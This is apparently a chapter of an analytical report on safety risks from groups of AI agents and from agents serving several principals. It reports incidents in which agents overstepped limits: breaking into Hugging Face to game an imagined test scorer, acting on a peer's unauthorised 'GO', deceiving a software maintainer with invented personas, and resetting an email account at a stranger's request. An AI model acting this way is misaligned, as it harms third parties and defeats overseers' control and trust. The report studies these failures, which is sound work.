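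The two readings are compatible if good group behaviour doesn't come with general ability and developers have to train models for it specifically. That would partly support the alignment-first view, because the remedy would still be a change to the individual model, as it was when Anthropic stopped Claude from forming cartels. But developers would need group tests to know what to change. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it rated the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Those scores alone gave no reason to expect Mythos 5 to do so much better than other models on hidden profiles.

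Training is most promising for failures that work against the agents' own goals, as in the hidden-profile tasks. It would probably help less with the job queue, or with a pricing game in which Anthropic's agents, each told to maximise its own profit, colluded almost at once.

### Copies of one model with one owner

Nearly all these groups consisted of copies of a single model, which probably makes some problems look worse than they would be in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that agents with different models and histories would be less likely to pick the same name or make the same mistake. But similarity may also have made truces easier to reach, because a Mythos 5 agent that offers peace is dealing with two others that reason much as it does. Opus 4.6 might have taken the same offer as a trick, and the 98 per cent figure doesn't measure how often mixed groups would settle.

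The conflicts are also partly artificial. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no program could meet, because an agent has to reveal its priorities when it can't satisfy everybody. This is a good way to find out whether teams and single agents have different priorities, but it can't show how often real work would force agents to choose. The server test is more realistic in this respect because it copied a real incident. But its agents couldn't have known about the clash in advance, whereas a company would often notice that it had ordered the same program in three languages.

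The fights lasted at most four hours and the game-building 12, so agents had little chance to build a reputation or hold a grudge. Longer contact could make them more cooperative, because people often cooperate with those they expect to meet again. It could also spread bad habits if owners kept the agents that won by force and replaced the ones that gave way.

The most serious limitation for multi-principal safety is that one experimenter owned every agent, as in many earlier experiments. The studies by Shen and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues also deliberately used teams with a common goal. (*Worse Together*, by Paliskara and colleagues, is one of the few studies that give each agent its own user.) The server test comes closer to a multi-principal setting because its three agents had incompatible instructions, much as if they worked for different people. But the agents didn't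 represent real people, so nobody lost anything when an agent gave way, and nobody could reward it for refusing.

Ownership also affects what happens after a truce. When the agents asked for a human to step in, a single owner could have picked a language. If the agents had belonged to three companies, the first company to call off its agent might have given a rival control of the server.

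## Incidents involving groups of agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, published another the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It is by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI.

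### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible because exploiting the flaw didn't give access to the flag.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a note in an internal service that other agents also used, asking for ideas. Other agents replied, and the service became a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved.

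The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly wanting to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

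In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags days earlier and passed. Instead, they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data before the company locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents a week later.

### What the group added

Much of the fault lay in the individual agents. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Agents rarely gave up, even after concluding that a task was impossible. Most of the agents that found the message board were already looking for a way to cheat.

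Working as a group made the agents more capable. When one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, it posted them, and hundreds of others built on that discovery and later ones. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the scorer that only the others could use. METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have achieved some of these things, even if it ran for a very long time, but says it is hard to tell how much of the cooperation helped and how much was a distraction. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

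Being in a group also made some agents less restrained. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

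However, imitation probably doesn't explain most of the participation. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. But only 21 of the 100 agents that METR examined mentioned helping their peers or the group, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. Nearly all had their own reason to want information about the scorer. The idea of looking at Hugging Face may still have come from the board. To measure that influence, researchers would need to give the same impossible tasks to agents that couldn't communicate.

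Agents sometimes restrained one another. One asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. A few agents refused to take part. But METR found none that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some reported problems to the message board instead.

### Could OpenAI have stopped it?

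People who favor aligning each system first can point out that measures aimed at individual agents would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. OpenAI also has a system that monitors agents' reasoning, but didn't run it on these evaluations. The company says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

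Testing an agent alone does not show whether it would obey a "GO" from a stranger. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

The incident gives less support to the case for central authority. OpenAI could have stopped all of these agents at any time, and it had several warnings. One of its teams noticed message-board activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the internal service they were using, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The rebuild happened to erase an earlier message board, but the people leading the response didn't know how important the board was, and the agents soon made another.

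So an authority also needs to understand what its agents are doing. Once OpenAI understood, it could end the evaluation, lock away the main model and impose new monitoring rules without anyone else's agreement.

### Agents that used one another's accounts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

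One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so the 122 runs weren't fully independent. If an evaluator counts each run as separate evidence of how a model behaves, one agent's misconduct may distort the results of several others.

The most serious behaviour, however, came mainly from a single agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this looks like a failure of single-agent alignment, made more likely by the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it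 couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its remit. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

Central authority worked better here. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert, although the misconduct had begun three days earlier.

### A harmful job in harmless pieces

The agents in a 2025 espionage campaign did roughly what their operator wanted. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a hacking group, which the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. One part of the system divided the work among Claude sub-agents and gave each a technical task that looked legitimate by itself. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six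 important points in each attack.

Making these agents more faithful to their operator would only have helped the hackers. Claude invented some of its results, which slowed the hackers down, and a more faithful agent might have invented fewer. The campaign is good evidence that monitoring each task separately isn't enough. It is less clear how much dividing the work mattered, because the hackers also lied to Claude about its purpose, and a single agent that believed the lie might have done much of the same work.

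Anthropic detected the campaign because it went on for so long, and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic was well placed to detect it because every agent was a copy of its own model. If the hackers had used several companies' models, each company would have seen only part of the attack.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's four lessons

Anderson draws four lessons from these incidents. One is that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group. The espionage campaign supports this well, but the Hugging Face case is weaker evidence, as Anderson partly acknowledges. OpenAI had left its monitoring off and was using models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks, and the agents were probably misbehaving before they met. The break-in better supports a different claim, that badly behaved agents can make one another worse.

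A single situation could also make many agents misaligned at once. Bad ideas might spread through messages, or many agents might become misaligned after reading the same file. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model, and most were stuck on similar tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour spread between agents and how much arose separately in each one. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggesting that spread through messages is easy to limit for now.

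He also recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. METR's investigation illustrates the risk of using the same one. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and copies of that model had joined the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Anderson's most speculative lesson is that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others because it needs more help. Groups that survive attempts to stop them will also be the more persistent ones. The evidence is mixed. The agents looked for help when they were stuck, and they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased it. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR examined, 66 also showed a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure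 or login details. But the agents were stuck because their tasks were impossible, which has little to do with ambition, and the group's main goal was to pass a test.

The last lesson is that training agents to avoid one kind of group failure may cause another. OpenAI trains some agents to share work with others, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of this training. Agents trained to stick to their own goals might collude less but fight more, as Claude agents did when Anthropic gave them incompatible instructions. Rewarding agents for their individual contributions could teach them to exaggerate their work or hide it from the rest of the team. This lesson is plausible, but METR didn't investigate whether OpenAI's explanation is right. Anderson thinks it would help to know whether Anthropic trains its models in a similar way, since Anthropic's models also coordinated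 without permission.

### One operator in each case

In each of the three incidents, the agents that worked together had the same operator (OpenAI, AISI or the hacking group). Hugging Face, the software maintainer and the organisations the hackers attacked were third parties. The incidents are strong evidence that developers need to study and monitor groups of agents, but they provide little evidence about agents with different principals.

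The agents that attacked Hugging Face often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw few explicit trades and no obvious free-riding. The agents had the same operator, which lost nothing when they shared. Agents working for rival companies would have reasons to keep valuable discoveries to themselves, so a similar group might be less likely to form. If one did form, it could be harder to stop, because no single company could shut down all its members. These incidents can't show which effect would matter more.

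### The 2010 flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved trading programs with many owners. US stock indices suddenly fell by 9 per cent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* One investor's program triggered the crash while selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of that share index. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

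CNNMoney (2010) reported that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy the contracts. These traders didn't want to keep the contracts and quickly passed them to one another like a "hot potato", a comparison that the brokerage Themis Trading discusses. Every resale added to the trading volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no additional investors want to own them.

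Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the flash crash had "no one culprit". In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading didn't change as prices fell.

This crash is good evidence for studying whole populations of agents. The programs had no shared goal and sent one another no messages beyond their orders, yet together they caused a crash that none of their owners seems to have wanted. Changing one program might still have prevented it, since the seller could have set a minimum price. Some of the trading was also dishonest. The trader Navinder Singh Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million for this and similar conduct, according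 to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

Unlike today's agents, the trading programs couldn't negotiate, make promises or ask one another for help. We therefore can't tell from the crash whether agents able to talk would have agreed to slow down, or whether their owners would have let them. The programs' owners also traded in a regulated market that kept detailed records of every trade, which let investigators reconstruct what had happened. Agents that deal with one another across the open internet may leave no common record.

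## What changes when agents serve different people

Paliskara and colleagues tested what happens when several people want the same limited resource and each sends an agent to get it. They used 77 scenarios in four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI models that can't cover all their jobs. In the second, four programmers want their bug fixes merged before a release deadline, but the shared machines can't test every fix in time. In the third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move someone else's routine appointment to fit each one in. In the fourth, up to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

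The researchers compared a *coordinator*, one agent that receives everyone's requests, with a team in which each person has their own agent and the agents can message one another. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario and scored how well the group did overall. The table gives results for two of the five models.

| Setting | Score | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
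|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Bug fixes | Value of merged fixes, as a percentage of the best possible | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got in on time and the displaced patient got a new appointment | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did.

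Much of this gap has little to do with rivalry. In the computing setting, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents acted in groups of four, but only 10 per cent did in groups of 16. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when it paid in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block. Agents that all worked for one company could easily make the same mistakes.

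Some behaviour does seem to result from agents having different users. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher for the group, perhaps because the agents often stopped less valuable jobs. But a researcher may reasonably object when a colleague's agent cancels her work, even if the group's score rises.

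### Many agents or many principals?

The coordinator and the team serve the same people, so the experiment changes the number of agents but not the number of principals. The studies by Shen and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues also compare one agent with many, and every agent in them has the same goal. To isolate the effect of having many principals, researchers would have to compare a team working for one principal with a team of the same size working for several.

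One of Paliskara and colleagues' remedies comes close to this. In the bug-fix setting, they gave every agent the release manager's priority list, as a single employer might. Opus 5 teams achieved about 97 per cent of the best possible value with the list, compared with 81 per cent without it. The agents, users and machines were the same, so the lack of a common ranking probably explains most of the gap in this setting. However, the list also told agents how important other people's fixes were, which they might not have known. An agent that accepts last place on the list also stops pressing its own user's case, so the remedy works partly by making the agents less like representatives of different people.

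How the facts reach the agents also matters. In half the clinic scenarios, each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did 36 percentage points worse as a team than as a coordinator when the facts arrived over several calls, but only 4 points worse when they arrived in one. For Opus 5, the gap hardly changed (14 and 12 points). Its agents often had the facts but didn't act on them, offering a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't message one another and had to rely on the clinic's shared notes.

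Better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score in the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. This shows that having separate agents needn't be a serious handicap when everyone accepts the same procedure. The comparison can't establish that a team is better, because the coordinator didn't get the new instructions.

All four settings used invented users and agents that had no history with one another. The researchers used Claude models to judge whether an agent had permission to stop a job, and didn't check those judgments against people's. The results are good evidence that dividing work among people's separate agents can lead to worse outcomes with current models, but weaker evidence about how hard agents would push for the interests of real users who had something to lose.

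### One agent with two principals

A coordinator avoids many of these problems, but it has to decide whose wishes count for how much. The economist John Harsanyi worked out the form such a compromise must take. A *utility* is a number for how much someone values an outcome, like the payoffs in earlier examples. If two principals agree about how likely every outcome is, then any Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities,

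*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>

where the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> stay fixed. Harsanyi's result doesn't determine the weights. Giving one principal all the weight and the other none is also Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped the second would cost the first something.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved that fixed weights no longer work when the principals have different beliefs. The numbers in its cake-sharing example also fit a holiday cottage that Dana and Omar own together. Each values having the cottage for a whole week at 30, for half the week at 20 and not at all at 0. They share an assistant that will decide on Sunday night who gets the cottage that week. Dana is 90 per cent sure that it will rain on Sunday, and Omar is 90 per cent sure that it won't. Sunday's weather doesn't affect how much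 either of them would enjoy the week.

They could tell the assistant to split the week whatever happens, or to give Dana the whole week if it rains and Omar the whole week if it doesn't.

| Policy | What Dana expects | What Omar expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the week | 20 | 20 |
| Whole week to whoever is right | 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 |

Both prefer the second policy, although one of them will certainly end up with nothing. An assistant that gives each owner a fixed weight can't follow this policy. If both weights are 0.5, giving either owner the whole week scores 15 and splitting it scores 20, so the assistant splits it whatever the weather. If Dana's weight is above 2/3, she always gets the whole week, and if it is below 1/3, Omar always does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, so the assistant could let the weather decide between them, but one owner would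 still expect no more than 20.

The assistant can carry out the policy by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened. Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and it rains. Dana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Omar's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Dana the whole week now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Omar scores 3, so Dana gets the cottage.

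Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that this is the general rule. A policy is Pareto-optimal for principals with different beliefs exactly when it judges how good an action is for each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and shifts weight over time towards whoever better predicted what the agent has seen. When the principals share the same beliefs, they predict equally well, so their relative weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weights. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule.

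This assistant sensibly puts more trust in the better forecaster's predictions, but it also gives her more of what she wants. Small disagreements can have large effects. Suppose Dana thinks each day has a 60 per cent chance of rain and Omar thinks it has a 40 per cent chance. After two rainy days, their weights are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16, so Dana's is 0.69. That is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cottage. Even if Omar's forecast was correct, two rainy days in a row had a 16 per cent chance of happening.

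The bet is also less attractive to an outsider than to Dana and Omar. Whatever the weather, one of them gets 30 and the other gets 0, an average of 15, whereas splitting the week would give them 20 each. They accept the bet only because each is confident of winning, and they can't both be right to be so confident. An outsider who thinks an agent should respect its principals' own judgment will still favour the bet, but one who cares about how things turn out for Dana and Omar has a good reason to prefer the split.

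Critch lists several other problems. His proof assumes that Dana and Omar know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own. If Dana had seen a weather forecast, Omar would do better to ask her about it than to bet against her. Either of them might misstate their beliefs to get a better deal. A Pareto-optimal policy might leave one of them worse off than if they had never shared an assistant.

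After the rain, Omar has lost the cottage and has good reason to go back on the agreement. Critch and Russell say that such deals depend on the principals staying willing to honour them, and they leave the case where principals still have some control over the agent for later work. This matters for the use they have in mind, in which two rival countries avoid a race by building one powerful AI system together. A bet that both sides like would make sharing more attractive at the start. But a country that predicted events badly could lose nearly all its influence over the system, and would probably try to stop the system before that happened.

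### Obeying the wrong person

An agent has to know who its principals are before it can weigh their wishes. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, lasting memory and broad control of their own virtual computers. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, but other people could also talk to it.

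In one of the study's eleven main cases, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent owned by another researcher, Chris, to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash agreed. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it eventually suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She confirmed when Ash asked, and it carried out the reset and lost access to its mail. Natalie had no authority over the account, so Ash should not have treated her confirmation as approval.

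In other cases, agents revealed sensitive information, accepted false identities or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Shapira and colleagues tested whether such failures could happen, not how often they do. They also let untrusted people talk directly to the agents, against the guidance for OpenClaw, the software the agents run on. A company could prevent some of these failures by checking who is giving an instruction.

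An agent needs to know what it owes to people who aren't its principals, as well as whom to obey. If Ash had checked identities and obeyed only Chris, it would have kept its email account, but it might also have told him Natalie's secret whenever he asked. People will be reluctant to deal with one another's agents if those agents can't keep a secret. Christiano's definition of alignment depends on what the operator wants, so it doesn't cover these obligations unless the operator happens to care about keeping promises to strangers.

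### Trading for different people

When agents trade for different people, the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one, even if both gain from the deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents sell their belongings and buy their colleagues', with $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and the agents then negotiated over the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but people were mostly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

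Anthropic also ran three more versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the better model was worth 12 or 13 per cent of the price to either side. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

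These price differences matter because the buyer and seller are different people. If one company had owned both agents in a deal, it would have had no reason to care about the differences, because the money would have stayed in the company. The experiment is therefore one of the clearest demonstrations of an effect that depends on having many principals.

The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice that they had lost out. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. A user with a weaker agent may therefore not realize that she needs a better one, and better instructions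 may not make up for the difference.

The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods with money from their employer, and all the agents came from one developer. Companies seeking profit would probably exploit a weak agent more ruthlessly. Someone who would otherwise have kept the bike in a cupboard may still be better off selling it for $38 than having no agent.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, for example to order a meal from a Mexican restaurant with free parking. In principle, such agents can help both sides. A restaurant may not list everything it offers, and an agent can easily ask dozens of restaurants about parking when a person wouldn't bother to call them all. The best models came close to the highest possible customer welfare, but only when the market's search tool worked ideally.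 Results got much worse as the market grew.

Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Developers could presumably train this habit out of a customer's agent, and newer models may already be better. But while the habit lasts, businesses have a reason to spend money on faster agents instead of better food. If one company owned both the customers' and the restaurants' agents and cared about the diners, it would have no reason to make the restaurants compete on speed.

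### Who chooses the weights

Putting one agent in charge of everyone's requests can stop such races, as well as the failures to read messages and set priorities that held back Paliskara and colleagues' teams. But their coordinators had an easier problem than one serving real people would, because the researchers had already decided how much each job was worth and measured success by the total. Nobody had to argue about whose research was more important. With real people, someone has to choose those values, and people have to tell the coordinator things they might prefer to keep private.

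*Social choice theory* is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should use it to decide whose views to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. The paper gives an example in which 23 people rank three options. Suppose these people share an assistant that is ordering dinner for them all.

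| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pizza | Sushi | Curry |
| 4 | Pizza | Curry | Sushi |
| 9 | Sushi | Curry | Pizza |
| 4 | Curry | Pizza | Sushi |
| 2 | Curry | Sushi | Pizza |

One method gives an option 2 points for each first choice and 1 for each second choice. Curry wins with 25 points, ahead of sushi with 24 and pizza with 20. Another method removes the option with the fewest first choices, which is curry with 6, and moves those votes to each person's next choice. Pizza then beats sushi by 12 to 11. A third method compares the options two at a time. Pizza beats sushi by 12 to 11, sushi beats curry by 13 to 10 and curry beats pizza by 15 to 8, so no option beats both of the others. The method then ignores the narrowest win, pizza's over sushi, which leaves sushi in first place.

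All three methods are reasonable, but each gives a different dinner. Better technology can't remove the problem, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options has every property one might want. Suppose a method must work for any set of rankings, produce a consistent group ranking, and put one option above another whenever everybody does. Suppose also that the group's ranking of pizza and sushi may depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they rank curry. The only methods that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Conitzer and colleagues say that people usually drop the last condition, which leaves many methods to choose from.

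Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids Arrow's result by using the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. But then someone has to put everyone's preferences on a common scale, as in delegation games.

An AI model may give some people's preferences more weight than others' without anyone having chosen those weights. Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then fitting a single scoring system to all the replies. Conitzer and colleagues point out that when people disagree, this method combines their preferences in a way that is hard to inspect and may be flawed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work, including proofs that such training methods can violate reasonable rules for combining preferences. A coordinator built on one of these models might favour some users over others before any of them made a request.

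Choosing who gets a say is just as difficult. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally count everyone the system affects. When that is too many people to ask, developers could question a representative sample or let people elect representatives, and someone would have to speak for young children. This is excessive for the shared dinner, where the 23 people could take turns choosing. But whoever sets the weights for a coordinator that allocates hospital appointments or a country's computing power has great power over other people, which is the main objection to centralised control.

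People can also refuse to share an agent. A researcher whose jobs always come last under her laboratory's coordinator may do better by sending her own agent to claim part of the budget before the coordinator allocates it. If enough of her colleagues do the same, they return to the arrangement in which Opus 5 teams got 30 per cent of the possible value instead of 64. Critch expects people to use separate systems instead when they can't agree on how a shared one should behave. To prevent that, the coordinator has to offer every user at least as much as they could get alone, or the laboratory has to ban private agents.

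## Whether loyal agents and free bargaining would be enough

If every agent served its own principal well, people might be able to settle their remaining conflicts by negotiation. Séb Krier makes the most ambitious argument for this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that agents could make bargaining so easy that people would settle among themselves many harms, such as noise and diesel fumes, that governments now handle with blunt rules.

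### The Coase theorem

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a delivery firm can save $8 a day by sending a van down Dana's street, and the fumes bother Dana as much as losing $5 a day would. If her child had asthma, they might bother her as much as losing $12 a day. The law could give Dana a right to clean air or the firm a right to drive there.

| Daily harm to Dana | If Dana has the right | If the firm has the right |
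|---|---|---|
| $5 | The firm pays her between $5 and $8, and the van uses her street | Dana offers at most $5, the firm refuses, and the van uses her street |
| $12 | The firm offers at most $8, Dana refuses, and the van goes another way | Dana pays between $8 and $12, and the van goes another way |

In each row, the van takes the route that is better for Dana and the firm combined, whoever has the right. This is the *Coase theorem*: if people can bargain at no cost and enforce what they agree, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal right at the start, and the right only determines who pays.

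In practice, bargaining takes time and money. If Dana has the right and the harm is $5, a deal is worth $3 a day to the two sides together. If arranging it costs them $4 a day, they won't make the deal, and the van will take the longer route. Governments often respond to such costs with a single rule for everyone, such as a ban on vans, even though one street may be full of asthmatic children and on another nobody minds the fumes.

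Krier expects a negotiation that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies once agents conduct it. Dana's agent could quote the firm a price for each trip, and waive it for a neighbour in labour who needs the fastest way to hospital. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, also predicts that agents will dramatically reduce the costs of trading, though the results will depend partly on whether agents work within one platform or across several. Obadia (2026) starts from the same prediction in the thesis behind ARIA's programme on secure agreements.

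Under Krier's proposal, the state would still have a role alongside bargaining. It would enforce contracts and forbid acts such as releasing a pathogen, which no payment should make acceptable. Courts or automatic deposits would have to back up the agents' promises, because easy communication isn't enough. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

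The starting rights also matter more than the table suggests. A poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute his land because he needs cash, even if the pollution does him great harm. Krier accepts this and would leave the choice of starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that nobody can force a government to keep its bargains. He hopes that public records of deals and automated audits would make cheating riskier for officials.

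To keep bargaining fair, Krier suggests that governments could pay for a basic agent for people who can't afford one, much as they pay for public defenders. He expects this to become cheap, and says that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But even a good agent can lose its user money if the other side's agent is better. In Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker model got worse prices and didn't seem to notice. A basic agent would therefore have to keep up with the best ones, which would cost governments much more.

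### What each side keeps to itself

Even free bargaining can fail if each side hides what it would accept. Suppose Omar is selling a bicycle to Dana. Only he knows the lowest price he would take, and only she knows the most she would pay. Each thinks the other's figure could be anything from $0 to $100.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in situations like this, no bargaining method that leaves both sides free to walk away and needs no outside money can produce a sale every time the bicycle is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

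Suppose Omar would accept as little as $40 for an item and Dana would pay up to $60. If they state these figures honestly and split the difference, the price is $50. But Dana can lower it to $45 by claiming that her limit is $50. Omar has the same reason to exaggerate his minimum, and if both go too far, they miss a sale that would have benefited them both. One way to remove this incentive is to charge Dana the figure Omar states and pay Omar the figure Dana states, so that neither can improve their own price by lying. But Dana then pays $40 and Omar receives $60, so someone else has to provide the other $20 for each such sale.

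The theorem shows that no cleverer scheme avoids the difficulty. If Dana's and Omar's values for the bicycle are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best voluntary method without a subsidy produces a sale only when the bicycle is worth at least $25 more to Dana than to Omar. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16 per cent of the total gain from trade is lost.

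More skilled agents wouldn't change this result, because it already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly and at no cost. More loyal agents wouldn't change it either, since an agent that wants the best price for Dana has a reason to understate her limit. The theorem refutes the idea that agents could find every deal worth making. Bargaining can still be useful, since keeping 84 per cent of the gain would be much better than never negotiating.

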